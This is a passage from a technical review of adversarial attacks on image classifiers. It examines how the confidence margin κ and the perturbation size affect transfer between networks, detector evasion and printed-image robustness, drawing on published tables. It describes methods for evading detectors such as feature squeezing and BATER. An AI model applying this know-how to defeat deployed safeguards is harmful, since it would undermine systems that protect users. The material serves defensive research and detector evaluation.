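At κ = 40, only the easiest target transferred every time. Transfer peaked at 87.4 per cent for random targets and at 30.5 per cent for the hardest target, the latter at κ = 35. The optimiser may have failed to produce very confident examples at high κ, so the fall in transfer there doesn't show that such examples transfer badly. The elastic-net attack, which also penalises the L1 change, transferred more often, peaking at κ = 50 with 98.6 per cent for random targets and 87 per cent for the hardest.

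The L2 distances rise along with the success rates. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean L2 change of 1.97 to make the source network alone predict a randomly chosen label. The examples that transferred at κ = 40 had changed 2.5 times as much, or about 45 grey levels per pixel if the change were spread evenly.

### Any wrong label and a chosen one on a defended model

Sharma and Chen (*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, 2017) varied κ for both goals against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues. They built their examples on three undefended networks at once, using 1,000 test digits and random targets. Each cell again gives the transfer rate and the mean L2 change of the successful examples.

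| κ | Carlini-Wagner: any wrong label | Carlini-Wagner: chosen label | Elastic-net: any wrong label | Elastic-net: chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9%, 1.70 | 1.1%, 2.48 | 39.9%, 2.64 | 27.4%, 3.21 |
| 30 | 71.3%, 3.70 | 69.4%, 4.86 | 94.5%, 4.19 | 85.8%, 5.18 |
| 50 | 99.1%, 5.60 | 92.9%, 8.04 | 99.6%, 5.84 | 98.5%, 7.71 |
| 70 | 99.0%, 8.10 | 34.8%, 10.88 | 99.8%, 7.72 | 67.2%, 10.36 |

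When the attacker accepted any wrong label, a larger confidence margin κ either helped or made no difference. When the attacker wanted a chosen label, the success rate peaked at a κ of about 50 and then fell sharply. The targeted attack probably reaches the limit on how much it can change the input at a smaller κ, because it needs a larger change for the same margin.

At a confidence margin of κ = 30, Carlini-Wagner examples aimed at a chosen label transferred almost as often as those aimed at any wrong label, but the successful targeted examples had perturbations 32 per cent larger. On photographs, with 1,000 classes and much smaller perturbations, targeted attacks have usually transferred far less often than untargeted ones.

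At the same margin, transfer varied with the attack and the number of source networks. At κ = 10, the elastic-net attack transferred a chosen label 25 times as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its successful examples had a larger L2 change, 3.21 compared with 2.48, but a smaller L1 change. At κ = 30, the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred a chosen label 69.4 per cent of the time with three source networks and 4.8 per cent with one. Its successful examples had changed by 4.9 with three sources and 3.2 with one.

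All these attacks went far beyond the L∞ budget of 0.3 for which Madry and colleagues had trained their network. At κ = 50 with a chosen label, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the most altered pixel in each image by 0.99 on average, almost from black to white. The results therefore don't show that the defence fails within that limit. Sharma and Chen argue that the limit is a poor measure of what people see, since the elastic-net attack left digits that looked only slightly altered.

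They also ran gradient attacks that have no κ, choosing for each the budget that transferred best. The iterative gradient attack got the chosen label 75.1 per cent of the time, with a mean L2 change of 7.4. In the earlier test by Chen and colleagues, a similar attack using the smallest budget that fooled the source transferred less than 2 per cent of the time. The tests differ in the victim and the number of source networks, so the budget may not account for the whole gain. Still, an attacker can get high transfer without setting a margin.

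A larger budget also lets a gradient attack reach a larger margin, so this comparison, like raising κ, changes both the perturbation size and the margin. Liu and colleagues' tests with random noise showed that a large perturbation also needs the right direction to transfer.

### Margin and distance in a linear model

A model with only two classes shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose that "beagle" leads "fire engine" by g logits on the source model, and that this lead shrinks by s logits per unit of L2 distance in the steepest direction. After moving a distance d in that direction, the attacker has a margin of

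κ = s · d − g.

The victim model has its own lead, g_v, and its own steepest slope, s_v. If the steepest directions of the two models form an angle θ, the attack reduces the victim's lead by s_v · d · cos θ. The attack transfers if this reduction exceeds g_v.

Suppose both leads are 2, both slopes are 2, and cos θ = 0.25. At κ = 0 the attacker has moved a distance of 1, and "beagle" still leads by 1.5 logits on the victim. That lead falls to zero at a distance of 4, where the margin on the source is 6, so examples transfer exactly when κ is above 6. The larger κ only makes the attacker move farther in the same direction; at a fixed distance, it cannot gain any more margin on the source. A plot of transfer against κ would still look like perfect support for the hypothesis.

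The effect of κ also depends on the scale of the source model's logits, so a value such as 20 or 40 is not a general threshold for transfer.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives the same relation for any two models that are nearly linear around the picture. For a perturbation of L2 size ε, the victim's loss rises by about

ε · (length of the victim's gradient) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The margin on the source does not appear. To do better within a fixed budget, the attacker has to find a source whose gradient points more nearly the same way as the victim's.

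Researchers sometimes cite this work for the claim that maximum-confidence attacks transfer better than minimum-distance attacks. The paper makes this claim but does not test it. It calls the claim widely acknowledged, refers to earlier studies, and adopts maximum-confidence attacks for that reason. According to the caption of its diagram, these attacks also require more modification. A direct test would scale a minimum-distance perturbation up to the full budget and compare it with a maximum-confidence perturbation of the same size. If the maximum-confidence perturbation transferred more often, extra distance could not be the reason.

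The paper also explains why an example with a high margin on the source model may not transfer. Some models have a very irregular loss that changes considerably when they are retrained on other samples of the same data. An attack on such a model may reach a local maximum of the loss that no other model shares, so the example fools the source with high confidence but does not fool other models. Simpler, more strongly regularised models have smoother losses, and the paper finds that they typically make better sources.

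### Tests within a fixed budget

On ImageNet, most transfer studies use the same L∞ budget for every attack, which removes part of the problem. Wang and colleagues compared untargeted attacks built on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and the other attacks take ten.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% |
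| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% |
| Momentum, with gradients averaged over several points | 100% | 84.7% | 64.3% |

The one-step attack fooled its own source on only half of the pictures, so the other half had no margin in any wrong class. It still transferred to both victims more often than the plain ten-step attack, which fooled the source almost every time. The attacks in the lower three rows have nearly the same success rate on the source but very different rates on the victims. Wang and colleagues did not report margins, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that transfer depends on how far a picture is pushed into the source's wrong region.

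Distance may still affect transfer, because two attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ in L2 distance. The one-step attack moves almost every pixel value by the full 16 levels. An iterative attack can reverse direction between steps, so many values may end up closer to where they began. An experiment would have to match the perturbations in more than one norm to isolate the effect of the margin.

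The best evidence that a larger margin helps an attack transfer comes from targeted attacks. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng and colleagues made 50 adversarial images on ResNet-50 with each of three loss functions and tracked the target class's average lead over the 20 highest-scoring other classes.

With cross-entropy, the target logit's lead grew quickly for a few steps, then levelled off as the target and competing logits fell together. With a loss that Li and colleagues designed to keep the gradient from fading, the lead took slightly longer to level off, and the attack transferred marginally better to VGG-16. With the logit loss, which only raises the target's logit, the lead kept growing and the chosen label transferred much more often.

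The three losses therefore rank in the same order by margin and by transfer, under the same kind of limit on the L∞ change. This supports the hypothesis better than a sweep of κ does, because the extra margin could not come from a larger L∞ change. However, the comparison covers only three losses on one pair of networks, and each loss also moves the picture in a different direction.

### Three ways to keep the margin growing

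Weng and colleagues then modified the loss in three ways to keep the margin from leveling off. Each modification adjusts the logits before the attack computes its gradient and leaves the victim model unchanged.

The temperature-based version divides every logit by a constant T and then applies cross-entropy. If the ordinary loss stalls when the target's logit leads by about 10, the loss with T = 5 stalls only when the lead before division is about 50. At T = 20, the logits on ResNet-50 behaved much as they do under the logit loss. This is expected because a very high temperature gives every non-target class nearly the same weight.

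The margin-based version has no constant to choose. At each step it divides the logits by the current gap between the highest and the second highest:

z̃_i = z_i / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎).

Once the target class ranks first, its scaled lead over the runner-up is always exactly 1, however large the unscaled lead is. Its probability in the loss therefore can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. At least 27 per cent remains for the other classes, so the gradient never vanishes.

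The angle-based version drops cross-entropy. In the last layer, the network describes the picture by a list of features, φ, and computes the target's logit from φ and a list of weights, W_t. The attack minimises

−(W_t · φ) / (‖W_t‖ ‖φ‖),

which is minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Weng and colleagues report that this improves transfer too, and that combining the versions improves it further. In their ImageNet tests, the modified losses outperformed earlier targeted transfer attacks.

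The angle-based result fits the paper's title less well than the other two. Doubling every feature would roughly double all the logits, and therefore the margin, but would leave the angle unchanged, so this loss does not reward that growth. If the loss still helps the attack transfer, part of the benefit must come from turning the image's features towards the target class, and the larger margin may be partly a by-product.

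The follow-up paper, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), also suggests that the margin isn't all that matters. It reports that the best version depends on the source model: a temperature of 5 for ResNet-50, a temperature of 10 for DenseNet-121, and the margin-based version for VGG-16. A higher temperature allows a larger margin, so if only the margin mattered, a temperature of 20 should work at least as well as 5 on ResNet-50. So that the attacker doesn't have to choose a version for each model, the paper proposes normalising the logits, which it reports transfers better than the logit loss.

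### A guarantee that grows with an ideal margin

In September 2026, in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues proved a lower bound on targeted transfer that rises with a margin. Their attack uses an image generator to build a new picture of a subject, such as a beagle, rather than adding faint noise to a photograph. The picture includes a secondary object in the background, which they call the carrier. The carrier may be a different kind of object that either looks somewhat like the target class or has been given more of its features, or it may be an instance of the target class, such as a fire engine behind the dog.

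The theorem assumes an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what a picture really shows. Let γ be the ideal probability of the target minus the highest ideal probability of any other class. Each real model differs from the ideal one by some amount on the attacked picture, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and D is an upper limit on the average of these differences over all the victim models the attacker might meet. If γ is positive, the proportion of those models that give the target label is at least

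1 − 2D / γ².

This follows from two standard inequalities. If a model prefers another class to the target, its probabilities must differ from the ideal ones by at least γ in total. By Pinsker's inequality, its divergence from the ideal is then at least γ²/2. By Markov's inequality, if the average divergence is at most D, then at most a fraction D / (γ²/2) of the models can be that far from the ideal.

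With D = 0.1, an ideal margin of 0.9 guarantees transfer to 75 per cent of models, while a margin of 0.5 guarantees it to only 20 per cent. Below a margin of about 0.45, the bound guarantees nothing. If D is 0.5 or more, it guarantees nothing at any margin.

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a claim about carriers by assuming that γ never falls as the carrier becomes more like the target, and that the same limit D holds for every kind of carrier. The claim depends heavily on the second assumption. An attack is meant to push real models away from the right answer, so a change that raises γ might also raise D, which could shrink the guarantee. A higher guarantee also doesn't prove that actual transfer is higher, although in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, carriers more closely related to the target did transfer better.

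The bound does not apply to the earlier experiments with κ, because they measure the margin in logits on a real source model, while γ is a difference between probabilities on an ideal classifier that nobody can observe. If an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a beagle, the ideal classifier still labels it "beagle", so γ is negative and the theorem does not apply, however large κ is.

The condition is awkward even for pictures with a carrier, because a positive γ means that the ideal classifier itself ranks "fire engine" first. A victim that gives this label has then arguably described the picture correctly. Jiang and colleagues report that people still saw the original subject as the main content of successful attacks. If the ideal classifier judges as those people did, γ is negative for these pictures too.

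## How the confidence of an error affects whether detectors catch it

A detector rejects inputs that show signs of an attack, so the attacker has to fool the classifier and get past the detector with the same picture. Some detectors miss most errors made with a large κ, while others catch them more easily than errors made with κ = 0. Detectors may respond to whatever is unusual compared with clean pictures, such as a very small margin, a very large one or a heavily altered image, which would explain both results. The experiments partly support this explanation, but they weren't designed to test it.

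The detection rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that the detector rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of clean pictures that it rejects. A detector can reach any detection rate if it rejects enough clean pictures, so neither rate means much without the other.

### What detectors measure

The simplest detectors measure how close the decision was. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the image if the ratio exceeds 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet. To pass, the top class must therefore lead the second by at least 1.4 logits on CIFAR-10 or 0.7 on ImageNet.

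Other detectors slightly change the picture or the classifier and check how much the output changes. Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, simplifies the picture by smoothing it or reducing its number of colours, then runs the classifier again. It adds up the differences between the old and new class probabilities and rejects the picture if the total is too large. A dropout detector runs the classifier on the unchanged picture about 30 times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and rejects the picture if the outputs vary too much.

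A third approach compares the network's internal features for the picture with its features for training pictures. A density detector checks whether many training pictures with the same label lie nearby. A Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the centre of that class, adjusted for how widely the class spreads in each direction. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detectors estimate how many directions the neighbouring points spread out in, and rely on this number differing between clean and adversarial pictures.

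The detector in *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) masks each pixel in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted label drops. These drops vary more from pixel to pixel in an adversarial image near a decision boundary than in a clean image.

### Why examples with κ = 0 are easy to catch

An attack with κ = 0 stops as soon as the wrong label's score matches the highest score among the other labels, so any detector that checks for a near-tie will flag the result. The ratio rule in *SafetyNet* would reject every such example, because the two highest probabilities are almost equal, but it would accept every example made with κ = 2. A detection rate measured only at κ = 0 could therefore fall from 100 per cent to zero after a small increase in κ.

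Smoothing has a similar weakness. Suppose a model has two classes and "beagle" leads "basset hound" by 8 logits on the clean picture. The attacker alters the picture so that "basset hound" leads by κ, and smoothing then undoes half of that change. "Basset hound" now leads by κ − (κ + 8)/2, or (κ − 8)/2. The score in the last column is the total change in the two probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2.

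| κ | Label after smoothing | Feature-squeezing score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beagle, 98% | 0.96 |
| 10 | Basset hound, 73% | 0.54 |
| 20 | Basset hound, 99.8% | 0.005 |

At κ = 20, smoothing still removes half of the attack, but the remaining margin is so large that the probabilities hardly change. If "beagle" had started 16 logits ahead of a more distant target, smoothing would have restored the label "beagle" even at κ = 10. In this model, more distant targets require a larger κ for the attack to survive smoothing.

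### Feature squeezing at larger margins

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) repeated Xu and colleagues' tests with larger values of κ, using the same networks and the same detection thresholds, which at most 5 per cent of clean pictures exceed. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10 and targeted either the next class in the list or the least-likely class. Sharma and Chen added attacks that accept any wrong label. The table shows how many of 100 pictures per dataset fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Each cell gives the rates for any wrong label, the next class and the least-likely class.

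| Dataset and κ | Carlini-Wagner attack | Elastic-net attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 24%, 7%, 7% |
| MNIST, 20 | 15%, 10%, 24% | 80%, 65%, 78% |
| MNIST, 30 | 64%, 67%, 91% | 95%, 97%, 93% |
| MNIST, 40 | 87%, 97%, 100% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 32%, 0%, 0% | 46%, 10%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 78%, 51%, 6% | 78%, 51%, 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 96%, 98%, 94% | 94%, 96%, 90% |
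| CIFAR-10, 70 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Where an attack always fools the classifier, the detection rate is 100 per cent minus the figure shown. At κ = 10, the detector caught every Carlini-Wagner example aimed at either of the two target labels Xu and colleagues used. But on CIFAR-10, at the same κ, it missed 32 per cent of the examples that could take any wrong label. Testing only attacks with a chosen label would therefore have overstated the detector's performance, even without raising κ.

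The CIFAR-10 results fit the two-class model. At κ = 30, the Carlini-Wagner attack got past the detector on 78 per cent of pictures when the goal was any wrong label, but on only 6 per cent when it was the least likely label, perhaps because smoothing undid more of the attack on a distant target. The MNIST results at the same κ went the other way, with 64 per cent getting past for any wrong label and 91 per cent for the least likely one.

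The way the MNIST detector simplifies pictures may explain the reversal. One of its two steps turns every pixel fully black or white. A change to a pixel survives this step only if it crosses the cut-off between black and white, so a few large changes should survive better than many small ones. Attacks that aim for the least likely class do change individual pixels more. The elastic-net attack, which concentrates its changes on fewer pixels, also did much better than the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 20, with a success rate of 80 per cent compared with 15 per cent when any wrong label counted.

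Raising κ also enlarged the change to the picture. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the typical change per value rose from 1.3 grey levels at κ = 10 to 6.5 at κ = 50 when any wrong label counted, and from 2.0 to 9.8 when the target was the least likely class. Sharma and Chen describe the elastic-net examples that passed the detector as only slightly distorted, but concede that the distortion is more apparent for least-likely targets.

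These tests don't separate the effect of the confidence margin from the effect of the distortion's size any better than the transfer tests did. An iterative gradient attack with no κ got past the detector on every picture in both datasets when any wrong label counted and the budget was large enough. On MNIST, that budget made the distortion obvious, but on CIFAR-10 no value changed by more than 0.07 of the full range, or about 18 grey levels.

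### Blurring and local dimensionality

Carlini and Wagner saw the same effect in 2017 with a simpler defence that averages each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square. After this blurring, 80 per cent of their low-confidence examples no longer had a wrong label. High-confidence examples could keep the wrong label, but they needed about three times as much change to the picture.

LID detectors are also sensitive to κ, even though they don't directly measure how unsure the classifier is. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested one on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that its performance depended strongly on the attacker's κ. The detector performed poorly even when trained on examples with many values of κ, and it was also ineffective against examples made on a different network.

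The sensitivity probably arises because the last layers of a network determine its logits. A picture whose logits are nearly tied between two classes tends to have features between those of the two classes, where few training pictures lie. Raising κ moves the features towards the wrong class and changes which neighbours the detector finds. However, the density near a border isn't always low. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test picture with the closest adversarial example their attack could find, and the adversarial example had the higher density score 80 per cent of the time.

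### Training on one level of confidence and testing on another

Yang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network, drawing the confidence parameter κ for each picture at random from the odd numbers 1 to 29. They chose this range to make the model about as confident in the adversarial pictures as in the clean ones. They trained four detectors on 1,000 of these pictures and their clean originals, then tested the detectors on new pictures with κ = 0, with the same mixture of values, and with κ = 50.

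The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The second column comes from a separate experiment, in which both training and testing used ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples, probably with κ = 0.

| Detector | Trained and tested on ordinary examples | Trained on mixed, tested at κ = 0 | Trained and tested on mixed | Trained on mixed, tested at κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 22% | 22% | 28% | 60% |
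| LID | 99% | 11% | 19% | 62% |
| Mahalanobis | 95% | 16% | 21% | 93% |
| ML-LOO | 99% | 34% | 59% | 97% |

After training on the mixture, the LID detector caught barely more than 10 per cent of the examples at κ = 0, which is the rate expected from random guessing. It caught 99 per cent of ordinary examples after training on those. If the ordinary examples did have κ = 0, the two tests used the same kind of picture and differed only in the training, so whether a barely successful attack is easy to catch depends on the examples the detector was trained on.

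Low-confidence and high-confidence attacks may even shift a detector's measurements in opposite directions. Across all possible thresholds, the mixed-trained LID detector tended to rate κ = 0 examples as less suspicious than clean pictures. Perhaps it learned from the more confident examples that a high value of some measurement indicates an attack, while examples near the border have a lower value than clean pictures. These detectors simply weight and add their measurements, so they can't treat both high and low values of one measurement as suspicious.

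Yang and colleagues' detector did best of the four on mixed-confidence examples. It applies the pixel-masking test to units in the middle layers as well as to the output, on the theory that these units may remain uncertain when the output is confident. It still missed 41 per cent of the mixed examples at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and 75 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Their claim that it can detect these examples is fair only in comparison with the other three detectors.

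The same order held for an iterative gradient attack when the budget varied instead of κ. After training on mixed budgets, ML-LOO caught 33 per cent of the examples made with a small budget, 84 per cent of those made with mixed budgets and 99 per cent of those made with a large one.

### Evidence that confident errors are easier to catch

In contrast to feature squeezing, *SafetyNet* reports more success against confident errors. Besides the ratio rule, it has a detector that records which units in a late layer are active, as a code of zeros and ones or, in another version, of four levels. The detector compares this code with codes from known clean and adversarial pictures. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth report that confident errors tended to have more abnormal patterns of activity, which made them easier to catch. DeepFool examples, which barely cross the decision boundary, were sometimes hard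 to catch.

On ImageNet, DeepFool also became much easier to detect when it had to produce a label outside the model's original top five. An attack that can choose any of 999 wrong classes can usually find an error nearby without disturbing the network's activity much. A test that allowed only distant labels would therefore have overstated this detector's performance, as it would have for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10.

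Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth then used the ratio rule to catch attacks that their activity detector missed. On CIFAR-10, attacks designed to pass the activity detector left the model with an average confidence of 69 to 75 per cent in the wrong label, compared with 95 per cent for clean pictures. Because of this lower confidence, the ratio rule rejected 44 to 63 per cent of the attacks, while rejecting only 7 per cent of clean pictures.

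This trade-off depends on the detector. The same researchers attacked a detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small neural network attached to the classifier. Two of the four attacks produced pictures with an average confidence of 96 to 97 per cent. The ratio rule rejected only 4 to 6 per cent of these, about the same share as of clean pictures.

*SafetyNet* does not give detection rates for one attack at several values of the confidence parameter κ. Its claim about confidence is based largely on comparisons between attacks, and DeepFool differs from the others in more than confidence.

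Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet and suggested a cause. They measured the margins of 500 clean pictures and of pictures from several untargeted attacks. Attacks that changed the pictures very little produced small margins, while projected gradient descent, which changed them heavily, produced large ones. Projected gradient descent was also the easiest to detect, probably because its large changes left visible traces in the pixels. All five detectors tested against it classified 95.6 to 99.7 per cent of the pictures correctly.

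The elastic-net attack was among the hardest to detect, and the same five detectors scored between 54.8 and 89.2 per cent against it. Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute this to both the slight changes and a margin that was "not quite low". If they are right, the attack was hard to detect because neither the picture nor the margin looked unusual.

Their own detector has one part that uses the picture and another that uses a gradient related to the model's confidence. Removing the picture part reduced the detector's accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner attack from 96 to 68 per cent but hardly affected its accuracy on DDN, an attack that leaves a small margin. Removing the gradient part reduced accuracy more on DDN, from 91 to 76 per cent, than on the Carlini-Wagner attack, from 96 to 92 per cent.

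One result conflicts with Sharma and Chen's. Feature squeezing scored 95.6 per cent against projected gradient descent in the ImageNet tests, although a similar attack evaded it every time on CIFAR-10. The networks, images and perturbation budgets all differed. The ImageNet budget was about 8 grey levels, less than half the CIFAR-10 budget, so smoothing may have undone enough of the perturbation to restore the correct label.

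### A detector that held up at κ = 10 and 20

*Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest measured evidence that confident errors are easier to catch. In its classifier, each weight is a random quantity, so the same picture produces slightly different outputs on every run. The detector, BATER, runs a picture many times and compares the spread of outputs in several hidden layers with the spread for training pictures with the same label. The table shows its detection rates against a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The last dataset in the table has 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels.

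| Dataset | κ = 0 | κ = 10 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 99.8% | 93.9% |
| MNIST | 97.4% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 14.6% | 89.6% | 64.2% |

On both sets of photographs, BATER caught far more examples at κ = 10 than at κ = 0, but somewhat fewer at κ = 20 than at κ = 10. On MNIST, raising κ helped the attacker slightly. The detection rate of only 14.6 per cent at κ = 0 shows that some detectors find even these examples hard to catch.

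However, the detector differed from column to column. Before each test, an automatic procedure selects the hidden layers that best separate clean from adversarial pictures, and Li and colleagues found that it selected different layers for high-confidence examples. They conclude that the detector can handle these examples "with proper layer selection". But a defender doesn't know which κ an attacker will use and would have to choose one set of layers for every κ, and these results don't show how well that would work. The LID detector also did well when its training matched the attack, but failed when the examples had several levels of confidence.

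### Whether one account fits both sides

If detectors look for departures from clean pictures, an attack should be hardest to detect when its margin is about as large as on a clean picture. A smaller margin indicates low confidence, and a much larger one indicates abnormally high confidence. The findings from *SafetyNet* and feature squeezing could then both be correct for the attacks each was tested on.

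Yang and colleagues' results support this when the training matches the test. LID, Mahalanobis and ML-LOO detected 95 to 99 per cent of ordinary examples but only 19 to 59 per cent of the mixed ones, whose confidence was similar to that of clean pictures. At κ = 50 they detected 62 to 97 per cent, even though they had not been trained on examples that confident. The combined density and dropout detector is an exception, since it did worst at κ = 0.

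The mixture could instead be hard to detect because it contains 15 values of κ, and a detector may be harder to train on varied examples than on uniform ones. Training and testing at a single intermediate value, such as κ = 15, would distinguish between the two explanations. If detection were still poor, the resemblance to clean pictures would be the more likely cause.

BATER's results are evidence against this explanation. Yang and colleagues needed values of κ between 1 and 29 to match the confidence of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so κ = 10 should be a fairly ordinary margin. Yet BATER caught almost every example made with κ = 10 on that dataset. This objection is not decisive, because the two studies used different networks, and a margin that is ordinary in one network can be unusual in another whose logits differ in size. Li and colleagues did not report the margins of clean pictures, which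 would be needed to settle the question.

Feature squeezing shows another limit of the account that extreme confidence makes a picture suspicious. Attacks evaded this detector more often as the confidence margin κ rose, and at κ = 70 they always did on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing rejects a picture only when squeezing changes the prediction too much, so an abnormally steady prediction passes. A larger margin can therefore keep helping the attacker when a detector has a threshold on one side only.

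Detection also depends on how much the attack changes the picture, apart from the margin. A heavily altered picture can have an ordinary margin and still show traces of the change in its pixels or in the early layers of the network. Raising κ removes signs of low confidence but adds to these traces, so its effect on detection depends on which of the two a detector measures. The evidence fits this explanation better than one based on margin alone. The explanation implies that no value of κ is best against every detector, and that combining a test for low confidence with a test for heavy alteration makes evasion harder.

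### Attacks that take the detector into account

An attacker who raises κ does not need to know that a detector exists, but one who does know can include the detector in the optimisation and search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. Against blurring, Carlini and Wagner had to change the image about three times as much when they relied on high confidence as when they attacked the blur and the classifier together as a single network. The joint attack needed no more change than an attack on an undefended classifier.

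Attacks designed to evade the dropout detector had to change images more. The detector caught 75 per cent of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner first included the detector in the optimisation, it still caught 60 per cent. They then required many randomly thinned copies of the network to all assign the target label, which succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times as much change, but still only about 5 grey levels per value.

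An attacker who knows the detector may even want the classifier to be less confident in its error. BATER's steps are hard to include in an optimisation, so Li and colleagues attacked it indirectly. They noticed that gradient attacks made the outputs of hidden layers vary more than usual, and added a penalty for large differences between the class scores. A larger κ has the opposite effect, because it increases those differences. With the penalty, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detection rate fell from 88 to 32 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 96 to 74 per cent on MNIST and from 90 to 61 per cent on the ImageNet subset.

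Higher confidence can help adversarial examples evade a detector that the attacker cannot see. In one test, Carlini and Wagner knew how a defender had trained a detection network but had no access to the network itself, so they built their examples against their own copy. On MNIST, low-confidence examples got past the defender's network 84 per cent of the time. High-confidence examples did so 98 per cent of the time, but they changed the image 28 per cent more. The higher confidence made the attack less dependent on details of the copy.

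Chen, Chen and colleagues tested their two-part detector against an attacker who knew about it. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 77.8 per cent without the detector to 7.0 per cent with it. The first figure is close to the classifier's accuracy of 78 per cent, so the attack probably fooled the classifier on almost every picture it had labelled correctly. The 7.0 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because the attack only added a penalty for detection to its loss, and a similarly direct approach had failed against dropout before Carlini and Wagner found a better one.

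### What a detector's authors should report

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, observe that detectors based on the model's confidence fail when an attacker keeps that confidence high. Their own detector combines several measurements, some of which still depend on the model's uncertainty, such as the proportion of slightly altered copies of a picture that get a different label. They report 90.7 per cent accuracy in sorting small ImageNet pictures into six categories, one for clean pictures and five for different types of attack. This overall figure does not show how accuracy varies with the wrong label's margin over the others, and a large enough margin would probably keep the label the same on most of the altered copies.

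Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors on more than MNIST, with strong iterative attacks, and against an attacker who knows the detector. They also recommend reporting detection and false-alarm rates instead of a single accuracy figure, including at minimum the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The choice of false-alarm rate can change how effective a detector appears. ML-LOO caught 59 per cent of mixed-confidence examples at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but only 25 per cent at 1 per cent.

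The later experiments suggest that authors should also fix the detector, including its choice of layers, before varying κ from zero to well above the margins of clean pictures. They should publish those margins and the size of the change at each κ. A control with changes of the same size but a smaller margin would show whether the confidence itself affected detection.

The test should also include attacks that accept any wrong label, because the attacker's goal clearly affects the results. At κ = 10 on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing stopped every Carlini-Wagner example aimed at the next class or the least-likely class, but let through 32 per cent of those that could end in any wrong label. The choice of goal may matter less when training a detector, since Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors trained on untargeted MNIST examples could also catch targeted ones.

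## Printed images, physical objects and deployed systems

Attackers usually find it harder to get a chosen wrong label than an arbitrary one, both in the laboratory and outside it. A printer, a camera or a turn of the head can undo a perturbation that works on an image file. In the one photo test that compared both goals with the same number of steps, the attack aimed at a particular label lost much more of its effect than the attack that accepted any wrong label. Later attackers recovered much of that loss by accounting for printing and viewing angle.

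### Pictures on paper

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial versions of the random samples of 102 ImageNet pictures from their digital tests, using an office printer. They photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the photos to Inception v3. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten and crop the pictures. The researchers pointed the camera roughly straight at the page under ordinary indoor light, without closely controlling the angle or lighting.

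Their measure, the destruction rate, is the percentage of pictures labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack that return to the correct label once printed and photographed. Suppose the network recognises 80 of 100 beagle pictures and an attack fools it on 60 of those. If 15 of the 60 are labelled "beagle" again after printing and photographing, the destruction rate is 25 per cent.

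The table gives the results at ε = 16. The last column comes from a second experiment, which used only confident errors.

| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Destruction rate, random pictures | Destruction rate, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, any wrong label | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
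| Iterative, least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on image files, fooling the network on almost every one, but the least effective on photos of printed images. The network labelled 60 per cent of those photos correctly, compared with 71 per cent of photos of the clean versions. The one-step attack reduced accuracy on photos from 80 to 36 per cent.

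The two iterative attacks took the same number of steps of the same size, so the difference between 40.4 and 72.2 per cent probably comes mostly from the goal. The samples are small, especially for the one-step attack, whose destruction rate was calculated from roughly 50 pictures. But the attacks ranked in the same order when Kurakin and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures digitally instead of printing them. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5 per cent of the untargeted examples and fewer than 20 per cent of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90 per cent of the iterative examples.

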